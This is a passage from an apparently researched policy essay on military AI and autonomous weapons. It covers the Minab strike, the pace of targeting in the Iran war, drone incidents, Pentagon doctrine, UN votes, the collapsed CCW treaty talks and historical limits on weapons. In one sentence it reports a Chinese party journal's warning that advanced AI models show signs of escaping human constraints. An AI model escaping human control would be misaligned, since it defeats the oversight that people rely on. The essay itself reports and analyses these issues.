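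Reed Albergotti, technology editor of the news site Semafor, argued three weeks after the strike that people were to blame. His article, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), cites former officers and others familiar with the campaign, who say the compound was probably on a list that analysts had built over decades and that the military mainly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. A program comparing old and new satellite images might have detected the school. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, also held the Pentagon responsible in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), citing American strikes that killed at least 42 people at an Afghan medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in Afghanistan in 2021.

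These arguments are right about where the error began, and the later account also explains why nobody caught it. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, although the officials could not say why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding errors in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If so, officers relied on a safeguard that did not exist, an example of the overtrust Horowitz describes. Palantir has since added a function that looks for such inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the matter.

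According to Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified objects with about 60% accuracy, against 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy was below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Recognition accuracy mattered less in the Minab strike, because the missiles hit the building that officers had chosen. The building's label was wrong, and a system with perfect recognition would have repeated the error unless someone had asked it to check.

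### Whether speed widened the Iran war

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the assault on Iran, about one every 86 seconds. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces, described the assault as nearly "double the scale" of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. DefenseScoop reported that he also said AI tools cut work that had taken hours or days to seconds, and that people would always make the final decisions. At Minab, American forces used the time that software saved to attack more targets sooner, and little of it to check them.

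The officials told the Los Angeles Times that planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. This is the first-strike reasoning in Schelling's model, in which a government that expects to lose less by attacking will attack at a lower level of fear. Faster targeting may therefore have made the war more attractive to the leaders who started it, but nobody has shown that it did. The United States planned a very large opening attack on Iraq without such software, and American and Israeli leaders had political reasons to attack Iran that were unrelated to Maven.

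Iran could still fight back after the attack. It fired missiles and drones at American bases and at American allies around the Gulf, in what an army investigation called the most intense sustained air attack on American forces since the Second World War. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Bahrain then attacked Iran. The war spread because governments responded to attacks on their territory, and a ceasefire collapsed in July after Iranian attacks on merchant ships. Each of these steps followed a political choice, and none required machines to act faster than ministers could decide.

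### When states lose or shoot down drones

Armed incidents short of war offer a better test of restraint, because the governments involved still had something to lose by escalating.

| Incident | Response and delay | Restraint |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019: Iran shoots down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz | The United States prepares strikes for that night; sanctions follow four days later | President Trump cancels the strikes |
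| March 2023: a Russian fighter hits an American drone's propeller over the Black Sea, and its operators crash it into the water | Defence ministers speak the next day; the Pentagon releases video a day later | No military retaliation |
| May 2025: India and Pakistan send hundreds of drones at each other during four days of fighting | Each side answers within hours or a day | Ceasefire after military officers talk by telephone |
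| September 2025: about 20 Russian drones enter Poland | NATO aircraft shoot down up to four that night; Poland calls for allied consultations within hours | No attack on Russia; NATO strengthens its air defences |

In 2019 Trump said he had called off strikes on Iran ten minutes beforehand, after hearing that they might kill 150 people, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of a drone. An Iranian commander said his forces had also held fire on a crewed American aircraft nearby with about 35 people aboard. Six months later, after a rocket attack killed an American contractor in Iraq, Trump had the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani killed. The contrast fits the finding from Lin-Greenberg's wargames that losing a machine provokes less than losing a person, although an attack on the American embassy in Baghdad, between the contractor's death and Soleimani's, also influenced Trump's decision.

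The incident also shows the value of delay, because Trump changed his mind after ordering the attack but before it began. If the United States had set a system to retaliate automatically against any battery that fired on its aircraft, Iranian soldiers would have died before anyone asked how many deaths to expect.

The American and Russian governments both had reasons to treat the Black Sea collision as a contained event. Russian pilots had dumped fuel on the drone and flown dangerously close to it, but its crew was at a distant base, so the United States lost only an aircraft. It could publish its video and keep flying. An American drone programmed to defend itself might have fired at the Russian jet and killed its pilot, which would have made the incident harder to contain.

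Poland had to work out whether Russia had sent the drones into its territory on purpose. Russia said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland, and Belarus said jamming had thrown some drones off course. Poland's prime minister rejected the idea that it was a mistake. NATO members had time to argue about this because they did not have to decide within seconds, and because the drones, many of them apparently unarmed decoys, killed nobody. Shooting at the drones also carried risks. The newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported that the worst damage, to a house in the village of Wyryki, came from a missile fired by a Polish jet.

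The exchange between India and Pakistan is the most worrying of the four, because both have nuclear weapons. It followed an attack on 22 April in which gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. Two weeks later India fired missiles at what it called terrorist sites. Drones came next, to probe and destroy air defences. India used Israeli-made Harops against radars, and said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones at 36 places in one night. By 10 May both sides were striking air bases.

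This fighting began with missiles and crewed jets, not drones. Drones may have helped it escalate, because each government could attack again without risking a pilot, which is the moral hazard that critics of Lin-Greenberg's result point to. The fighting also escalated without machine speed, since people ordered each round and each took hours. Even so, in four days the targets moved from alleged militant camps to major air bases. The slow pace left time for foreign governments to intervene and for the two armies to telephone each other.

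### Whether cheap drones favour the defender

A common argument in 2026 is that cheap drones make attacks harder and so may stabilize a front. In Ukraine, drones monitor a belt many miles deep on both sides of the front line, and soldiers who gather or drive through it are likely to die. Russia took less than 1% of Ukraine's territory in 2025 despite very heavy losses. If the defender's advantage is this large, a government has less to gain from a surprise invasion and less reason to fear one, which raises Schelling's threshold for striking first.

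Costs may also be shifting in favour of defence. An interceptor drone costs a few thousand dollars, compared with tens of thousands for a Shahed and millions for an American Patriot missile. Cheaper interceptors let a defender answer a mass attack without running out of money first.

Drones are only part of the reason the front in Ukraine moves slowly. Mines, artillery and a shortage of infantry also slow it, and the Western Front was static in 1915 without drones. The stable front has not brought peace, and Russia has kept attacking despite heavy losses.

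Attacks far behind the front suggest the opposite. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked bombers at Russian airfields, including an airfield in Siberia more than 2,500 miles from Ukraine, with 117 drones it had smuggled into Russia in trucks. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and about ten of those destroyed. Twelve days later Israel opened its war with Iran partly by using drones, which its agents had hidden inside the country, against air defences and missile launchers. In both cases small, cheap weapons destroyed costly ones before they could leave the ground, as Ellsberg feared would happen to unprotected missiles in Europe.

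Some of the Russian bombers could carry nuclear weapons, so Russia might have treated the attack as a threat to its ability to retaliate. It responded five days later with a large wave of missiles and drones against Ukrainian cities. Russia had launched a record 472 drones the night before the raid, so observers could hardly distinguish the retaliation from its regular attacks. It still had its submarines and missile silos, which may explain why it was able to wait. A state with a few dozen aircraft and no submarines might have felt much less secure.

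Neither operation depended on machine speed. Ukraine prepared its raid for about 18 months, and pilots flew the drones over Russian mobile networks, with software ready to take over if the signal failed. The surprise came from hiding the weapons close to their targets, which also removed the long flight that would have given defenders time to react.

Drones can favour the defender on a watched front and the attacker against exposed aircraft hundreds of miles behind it. Two states could therefore have a stable border but a strong incentive to strike each other's airfields first. Governments can reduce that incentive by building shelters and spreading aircraft out, although few shelters are cheap. Even a mostly successful defence can leave gaps. When Iran attacked American bases in March 2026, American and allied forces intercepted most of what it fired, but one undetected drone killed six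 soldiers in Kuwait, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*.

Kempkey and colleagues think that smaller wars could speed up competition in military AI, and that whether this raises the risk of a war between great powers depends partly on whether the technology favours offence or defence. The wars since 2019 suggest that it favours defence when tanks cross open ground, but offence when bombers are parked on a runway. They provide much less evidence about fleets, submarines or satellites, which would matter most in a war between the United States and China.

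### Who pressed the button

Public information often does not establish how far a person was involved in a particular attack, as Anews notes, and a drone's wreckage does not show whether it was operating autonomously. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in 2020, and said its makers had programmed it to attack without a data link to an operator. Some journalists called it the first autonomous killing. But the panel did not say that a drone had killed anyone on its own, and the manufacturer said that an operator must approve each attack.

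Governments' assurances are no easier to check. Ukraine's ministry says a person makes the decision to use force, and the Pentagon says its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. However, NDTV reports that American targeting doctrine now envisages AI starting actions while people monitor. Both assurances could be true whether an officer studied a target for an hour or approved it in 20 seconds, and whether a pilot marked a tank or a shape that the software had suggested.

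Even perfect records of these wars would not show whether a flash war could happen. Russian and Ukrainian drones met after the two countries were already at war, so they could not have started it, and most had a human pilot. India and Pakistan were in a crisis when they exchanged drones, but people directed most of the attacks and hours passed between them. In Iran, one side had far better targeting software than the other. No two states have yet faced each other in a crisis in which both had large forces that fire without waiting for a person. The leaders who showed restraint in 2019 and 2023 still had time to decide.

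## What governments have ordered, said and voted for

Whether leaders will still have time to decide in a future crisis depends on how much authority governments mean to give their machines. The best public evidence of their intentions is what they have ordered, said and voted for. Orders are stronger evidence than statements because they direct what soldiers and contractors do and take effort to change, whereas a government can easily repeat a phrase after a summit. The American record is much fuller than the Chinese or Russian one, because American officials publish more and reporters obtain some of the rest. American documents that favour automation are therefore easier to find, but that does not prove that the United States is ahead.

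### American orders

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Both versions require designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgment by choosing when and where to release a weapon that then finds its own targets. Neither version bans weapons that attack without a person's approval, though people often think the directive does.

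The directive restrains the Pentagon mainly by requiring senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development starts and again before troops receive them. These officials look for evidence that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. They also check that it will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews if the military need is urgent.

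Some weapons are exempt from the reviews, including supervised guns such as the Phalanx when they defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. The 2023 revision added supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles by firing at equipment. This addition matters even though nobody dies when one drone shoots down another, because it covers something close to the start of Altmann and Sauer's scenario, in which two swarms mistake each other's movements for an attack. A supervisor must be able to stop these weapons, but that may be of little use in a clash that lasts a few seconds.

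In March 2016, Robert Work said that a rival's willingness to delegate decisions to machines might force the United States to do the same. He also said the United States would give machines lethal authority only over things that happen faster than people can react, such as cyber and electronic warfare. Any kind of combat could fall under that exception if it became fast enough.

In April 2026 the American military approved new targeting doctrine with a chapter on the future. The Pentagon has not released the document, but NDTV carries Bloomberg's account of it. The doctrine includes a prediction that AI will start actions while people monitor them. It also states that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

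The chapter is a forecast, not an order to buy or use such a system. Its drafters warn against relying on AI output without human oversight and call for clear ethical guidelines, but do not supply any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". That could be true today even if planners are preparing for something else, and it leaves open which decisions count as critical.

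In the chapter, American automation depends partly on what rivals do. If Chinese planners reason the same way, both countries could automate even though each would have preferred that neither did, as in Jervis's stag hunt. Because the doctrine is not public, foreign governments have to judge it, including the limits that would remain, from press reports and their own spies.

A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic, whose models it uses on classified networks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. The dispute suggests that officials did not want a supplier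 to set the limit for them, but it does not establish that they planned to exceed it.

### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, the highest rank now in use. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) quotes his reason: "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." He was talking about how slowly the Pentagon buys equipment, not the speed of combat.

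A one-page memo of 30 November set the timetable for the new command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Officials are to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December, propose a commander by 7 January and have a first version working by 1 October 2027. A command of this kind needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defense secretary could delegate whatever authority he already has if Congress does not act.

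Congress also has a say over how much the command can spend, because its planners want procurement powers that normally belong to the army, navy and air force. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, a little over 1% of the total. That money covers many drones and boats that people steer remotely, so it is a poor measure of how much authority machines will have. The memo describes the command's mission as supplying cheap uncrewed forces in large numbers and "winning the cost exchange". Commanders with thousands of drones will not have thousands of pilots, and the shortage may push them towards autonomy even if nobody orders it.

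### Chinese and Russian positions

China told the CCW's expert group in April 2018 that it supported a ban on using, but not developing, fully autonomous lethal weapons. A Chinese working paper that month listed five features such a weapon would have: it is lethal, nobody intervenes at any point in its operation, nobody can stop it once it starts, it kills without regard to conditions or targets, and it can learn and go beyond what people expect of it. The ban would still allow a drone that hunts tanks by itself but has an off switch. Since an army has little use for a weapon with all five features, China could support the ban and give up almost nothing.

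Chinese military writers have been franker about speed. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a CNAS study, quotes Chen Hanghui, a scholar at a Chinese army command college. Chen predicted that combat would become too fast for the human brain, and that commanders would then have to leave much of the decision-making to machines. One scholar's prediction is not policy, but American officers have written similar things. People on both sides therefore expect the same pressure, and each side can read the other's predictions.

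In November 2026 Qiushi, the theory journal of China's Communist Party, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also said that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The essay is about AI in general, so it is weak evidence about drones or missile defences, but it makes it harder to argue that Chinese officials are indifferent to losing control.

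Russia has opposed new rules openly, and for longer and more consistently than China or the United States. It says that the existing laws of war are enough and that the CCW's expert group is the only proper place to discuss the matter. When the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted on its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, the Russian delegate announced a vote against the whole text and separate votes against four of its paragraphs, according to the United Nations record. Russia's votes have matched its conduct in Ukraine, where it has used drones that may choose their own targets.

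### Two understandings between presidents

American and Chinese leaders have twice agreed in words that people should stay in charge.

| | Biden and Xi, Lima, November 2024 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Military decisions that involve AI |
| American account | A written White House statement that humans should keep control of the decision | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's description in a television interview; Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" |
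| Chinese account | An official summary that made the same point | A statement that AI should stay "always under human control" |
| Definition of human control | None | None |
| Means of checking | None | None |

In the Lima understanding, both governments put the same commitment in writing. They probably gave up little by doing so, since neither seems to have wanted a machine to decide on a nuclear launch. The wording is also narrow and leaves out early warning and the advice a president receives.

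The Shenzhen understanding is potentially much wider and much less certain. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent describes it in two ways. He first says humans should be involved in every military decision made by "SI", the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. Later in the same interview, he says no major military operation should start without human involvement.

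Taken literally, Bessent's broader version would forbid a ship's gun from firing in automatic mode. His narrower one would allow almost everything that armies do now, including the assault on Iran, which commanders launched, and the strike on the school in Minab, which people approved. A clash between two drone patrols would not be a major operation when it began, but theorists of flash war worry about how such a clash might grow.

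China's published account does not settle which version is right. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports the Chinese phrase about human control and notes that Trump gave no details of the guardrails. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), the agreement on military decisions appeared in no written statement after the talks. The two presidents may have agreed on more than they published. But without a text, officers in either navy have nothing to follow, and neither government could accuse the other of breaking the agreement.

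Bessent also said that the agreement would not affect competition between the two countries. Four days before the interview, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The restrictions are consistent with a promise about human control, but they give Chinese planners another reason to suspect that the United States wants a lead more than restraint.

### A declaration, and a vote on nuclear command

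The United States has been more willing to sign principles that it wrote itself. In February 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 governments later endorsed. These governments promise, among other things, to have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, to test systems throughout their lives, and to be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. The declaration is not binding and has no means of checking compliance, and China and Russia have not endorsed it.

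The first version of the declaration also called for humans to stay in control of every action critical to decisions on nuclear use. The version that other governments endorsed in November 2023 omitted this. The United States had made that promise about its own forces in 2022 and did not withdraw it, but the omission let governments join the declaration without taking any position on nuclear weapons.

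Two years later Mexico brought a resolution on the same subject to the United Nations. Its text, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over the systems that command nuclear weapons and carry orders to them, including any that use AI. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2025 by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, and Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, list five of the nine nuclear-armed states among the opponents in committee: the United States, Russia, France, Israel and North Korea.

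Most nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people will keep control of nuclear weapons, so it would be wrong to conclude that those five want machines to launch them. They may have objected to other parts of the text, which covers much more than the launch decision and opens by looking forward to the total elimination of nuclear weapons. A state whose computers already sort radar signals could reasonably ask what human control over that work would require. Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) attributes the resolution's limits to rivalry, uneven commitments, and the divide between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. Even so, the opponents rejected a chance to repeat their own promises in a form that others could hold them to.

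The United States opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general, which asked for a three-day exchange of views and passed in committee by 166 votes to five. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that American diplomats said it risked a "global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024, under President Biden, so the change reflects a new government's view of international rules at least as much as anything in the text. The exchange took place in Geneva in June 2026, and Klare calls it the first such gathering under United Nations auspices.

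### Four votes on autonomous weapons

The General Assembly's First Committee, in which every member state can vote on disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons each autumn since 2023.

| Committee vote | For | Against | What the resolution asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | A report on states' views |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | Talks in New York open to all states |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | A finished set of elements for an instrument, "with a view to future negotiation" |
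| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | Negotiations on rules |

The requests became more demanding while the majority stayed about the same size, which suggests that most supporters meant what they voted for in 2023. But states give up little by voting in favour, and most of the 163 have no prospect of building a large autonomous force. The General Assembly also cannot require states to negotiate.

The opponents changed more than the supporters between 2023 and 2026. According to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against in 2023, the United States voted in favour, and China, Israel and North Korea were among eight abstentions. By October 2026 the five opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous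 weapons* (2026). Because Russia and the United States voted on opposite sides in 2023, a shared interest in new weapons cannot fully explain why they now vote together.

### Five days in Geneva

The General Assembly can ask for negotiations, but it has left the drafting to the CCW, where all 128 members must agree. In September 2026 the CCW's experts reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch criticizes the text for leaving out much of the progress states had made, but considers it a sufficient basis for negotiations. It counts 76 states calling for negotiations. A year earlier, 42 had called for them in a joint statement, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025).

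The decision fell to the CCW's five-yearly Review Conference, held from 16 to 20 November. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year. More members backed a slower plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what happened to the wording.

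| When | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
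| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Magnus Løvold, who wrote this account, campaigns for a treaty, and the final talks took place behind closed doors. Other reports agree on the outline but differ on who was to blame. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, attributes the failure to Russian objections. Khaama Press, drawing on Reuters, also names the United States and Israel as opponents. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, but writes that only Russia was still objecting at the end. Russia's chief delegate reportedly insisted that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind.

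The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, confirmed to reporters that the obstacle was the word "negotiate", which some delegations would not accept. Diplomats fight over such words because they set expectations. A government that has agreed to negotiate a protocol has to explain itself if it later refuses to sign one. If it has agreed only to elaborate an instrument, it can end up with voluntary guidelines and still say that it kept its commitment.

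The consensus rule gave the advantage to the states that minded failure least. The expert group's mandate was about to expire, so if the conference had agreed on nothing, the CCW would have had no process on autonomous weapons. Russia was willing to accept that outcome but the treaty's supporters were not, so the supporters made nearly all the concessions. Consensus is hard to reach even without a determined opponent. If each of the 128 members independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, all of them would accept it only 28% of the time. Governments do not decide independently, and small ones rarely block alone, but the calculation shows how little opposition it takes to block agreement.

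Under the new mandate, a group of experts has two years to produce the instrument and recommend its legal status. Turning it into a binding protocol would again require consensus. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open, A News reports. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Nothing in the mandate rules out a treaty, but Russia and the United States still have the veto they used in November and have given no public sign that two more years would change their positions.

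### The case against binding rules

Opponents of a treaty have legal objections as well as an interest in the weapons. The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, as A News notes, so an attacker must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. A commander who releases a drone that cannot meet these requirements already breaks the law. Opponents argue that a new treaty would either repeat these duties or forbid weapons that can be used lawfully, such as a ship's missile defences. The Red Cross replies that the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to predict and limit, so it is difficult for a commander to know in advance whether an attack will be lawful.

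The United States made a more positive case in a 2018 working paper for the CCW's experts, *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. It argued that weapons that guide themselves can be more accurate and that munitions that deactivate themselves leave fewer hazards behind. It also suggested that robots could reduce the need to fire immediately in self-defence, since a robot can hold fire where a soldier might not take the risk. This is the best reply to the fear of machine speed, because an uncrewed force could wait longer before firing than a crewed one. But it holds only if commanders are willing to lose the machine, and in Altmann and Sauer's scenario the swarm fires early because its owner does not want to lose it.

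Opponents can also object that software is hard to inspect without exposing secrets. This objection is strongest against a total ban and weaker against rules that a state would want its own forces to follow anyway, such as those Shugart proposed for safe conduct between uncrewed ships.

Løvold concludes that serious states must now pursue a treaty outside the CCW, where a majority could adopt one without Russia or the United States. Such a treaty would not bind either of them. The CCW's consensus rule at least keeps the largest military powers in the negotiations, and any text they accept will cover the forces most likely to meet in a crisis. But so far the rule has led to a text with little in it. The CCW has adopted no new protocol on a weapon in about 30 years, since it banned blinding lasers in 1995 and tightened its rules on mines the following year.

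The treaty that campaigners want would deal with only part of the danger of unwanted war. The CCW aims to protect civilians and spare soldiers needless suffering, and the debate in Geneva has kept to those subjects. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Two rival swarms over the South China Sea might fall under neither prohibition. They would shoot at drones, far from any civilian, and each could behave predictably in its own side's trials, which cannot show how the two would behave together. Limits on where and for how long an autonomous weapon may operate would help more, because they could keep the swarms out of each other's range.

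## Limits on weapons since 1899: which held and why

The diplomats in Geneva are trying to limit weapons whose use in war is still changing, as delegates at The Hague did in 1899. The Hague delegates banned expanding bullets, shells filled with poison gas and projectiles dropped from balloons, four years before the first aeroplane flew. Armies have largely kept expanding bullets off the battlefield, but within a year of the start of the First World War, Germany had bombed cities from the air and used gas. Contrasts like this are the main historical evidence on whether states would keep to a limit on autonomous weapons.

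### How researchers compare the cases

The usual way to study limits on weapons is to collect past attempts, judge whether each one succeeded and look for what the successes had in common. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, did this for 44 attempts, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions. They count an attempt as successful if it restrained what states built, deployed or used, so a treaty that states ignore is a failure. Restraint can also succeed without any agreement, as when the United States and the Soviet Union both developed anti-satellite weapons and then cancelled their programmes in the 1980s.

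In their account, states must want a limit and be able to make it work. In deciding whether they want it, states weigh the weapon's military value against its horror, which includes cruel injuries, civilian deaths and danger to stability. Whether the limit works depends on how clear the line is, whether armed forces can obey it and still fight, whether each side can see what the other is doing, and how many states have to take part. Their account builds on earlier lists of factors by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, and all four writers think military value probably matters most.

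A weapon's military usefulness and its horror do not fully explain which limits held. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, but nine states keep them because no other weapon can replace them. Gas is useful too, because it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks that make it hard to see, breathe and shoot, yet most states have given it up.

### Rules that broke down in war

The Hague ban on dropping projectiles from balloons was to last five years. Delegates feared machines that could cross a front line and bomb defenceless cities. In 1907 they renewed the lapsed ban and added a rule against bombarding undefended towns by any means. Soon after war began in 1914, a German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège and killed nine civilians. Before long, all sides were bombing each other's cities.

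In September 1939 President Franklin Roosevelt asked the governments at war to promise not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany bombed Warsaw anyway, arguing that a city with air defences was not undefended. It was more careful with Britain, which could hit back. In the summer of 1940 both air forces were officially attacking only military targets, but their inaccurate bombs often hit homes. The escalation that followed began by accident on 24 August, when several German crews got lost at night and bombed central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Germany then began the mass bombing of London.

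The limit on gas failed in the First World War but largely held in the Second. In April 1915 German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine near Ypres, and their government claimed that this was legal because the 1899 ban covered only gas in projectiles. Both sides then used gas until the end of the war. When the Second World War began, all the major powers had stocks of gas, but none used it in battle on any scale against an enemy that could reply in kind. Japan did use it against China, which had none.

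Scharre and Lamberth credit this restraint to fear of retaliation, to the knowledge that gas had not been decisive in the previous war, and to a clear line. They take the point about clarity from Schelling, who observed that "no gas" avoids the questions of how much, where and when that "some gas" would raise. Leaders could also control gas by keeping it in depots, whereas limits on bombing depended on crews judging in the dark what was below them.

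Submarine warfare shows how a rule can fail even when commanders start out obeying it. Under the law of the sea, a warship had to warn a merchant ship and get its crew to safety before sinking it. German submarine captains mostly followed this rule in 1914. But a surfaced submarine is easy to ram or shell, and it has no room for another ship's crew. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to treat any approaching submarine as hostile, which made obeying the rule more dangerous. In February 1915 Germany declared a war zone around Britain and began sinking merchant ships there without warning. It restrained its captains for parts of 1915 and 1916, then declared unrestricted submarine warfare in January 1917.

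After the First World War, Britain proposed abolishing submarines. France and others refused, and treaties in 1930 and 1936 repeated the old rule against sinking merchant ships without warning. Hitler ordered his navy to follow the rule on the day Britain declared war in 1939, but within weeks Germany allowed attacks without warning on several kinds of merchant ship. The United States had protested against German submarine warfare in 1915, but it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

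### Weapons that armies could spare

In 1995 members of the CCW banned lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, before any army had fielded them. The reasoning behind the ban is odd, since the laws of war allow a soldier to kill an enemy, which is worse than blinding him. But armies gave up little, because they can still use lasers that dazzle an enemy briefly, which has much the same effect in battle.

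The drafters also defined the weapon by its purpose, which has helped the ban last. An 1868 declaration instead set a technical limit, banning explosive projectiles lighter than 400 grams, and armies now routinely fire grenades and other explosive rounds below that weight. But they have kept to the declaration's purpose, since they do not normally use bullets meant to explode inside the body.

Land mines were harder to give up. A 1980 CCW protocol let armies keep them but required them to mark minefields near towns or keep mines away from civilians. Many armies ignored it, and by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. The CCW's members could act only by consensus, and in 1996 they agreed only to tighten the rules. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate outside the CCW, and in 1997, 122 states signed a treaty banning antipersonnel mines. By 2022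 the treaty had 164 members, and states had removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines.

The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. Russia has used at least seven types of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine since 2022, according to Human Rights Watch. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbours of Russia, announced in 2025 that they would leave the treaty. The ban did put some pressure on states outside it. In 2014 the United States promised not to use antipersonnel mines except in Korea, but dropped the promise in 2020.

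Løvold wants campaigners to take the same route for autonomous weapons. Judging by the mine treaty, this could shrink the world's stocks and make the weapons less respectable, but the states most likely to fight a major war would probably stay out, and some members would probably leave when they felt threatened.

### Limits that a rival could check

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 between the United States and the Soviet Union restricted a defensive weapon. A good missile shield on either side would have threatened the other's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack and prompted it to build more missiles. Limiting defences therefore made both sides safer. Each side used its own satellites to check that the other complied. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew because it feared missiles from North Korea and Iran, which were not parties to the treaty.

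The INF Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, which would have given their targets little warning. Although the United States and the Soviet Union worried mainly about nuclear missiles, they also banned conventional ones in those classes, because a missile's type is easier to check than its warhead. Inspectors visited sites in both countries until 2001, under the narrowed access that Coe and Vaynman describe. Russia later complained that China could build missiles the treaty denied to Russia. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the treaty by testing a banned missile, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. The inspections had ended well before that accusation, so the episode provides little evidence about whether they worked.

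The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. While the Soviet government was signing the convention, it was secretly building a new biological weapons programme, which continued into the 1990s. The 1993 treaty on chemical weapons provided for inspectors, and by 2022 they had verified the destruction of 99% of declared stocks. But Syria used gas even after joining, so inspection does not stop a government that is willing to be caught.

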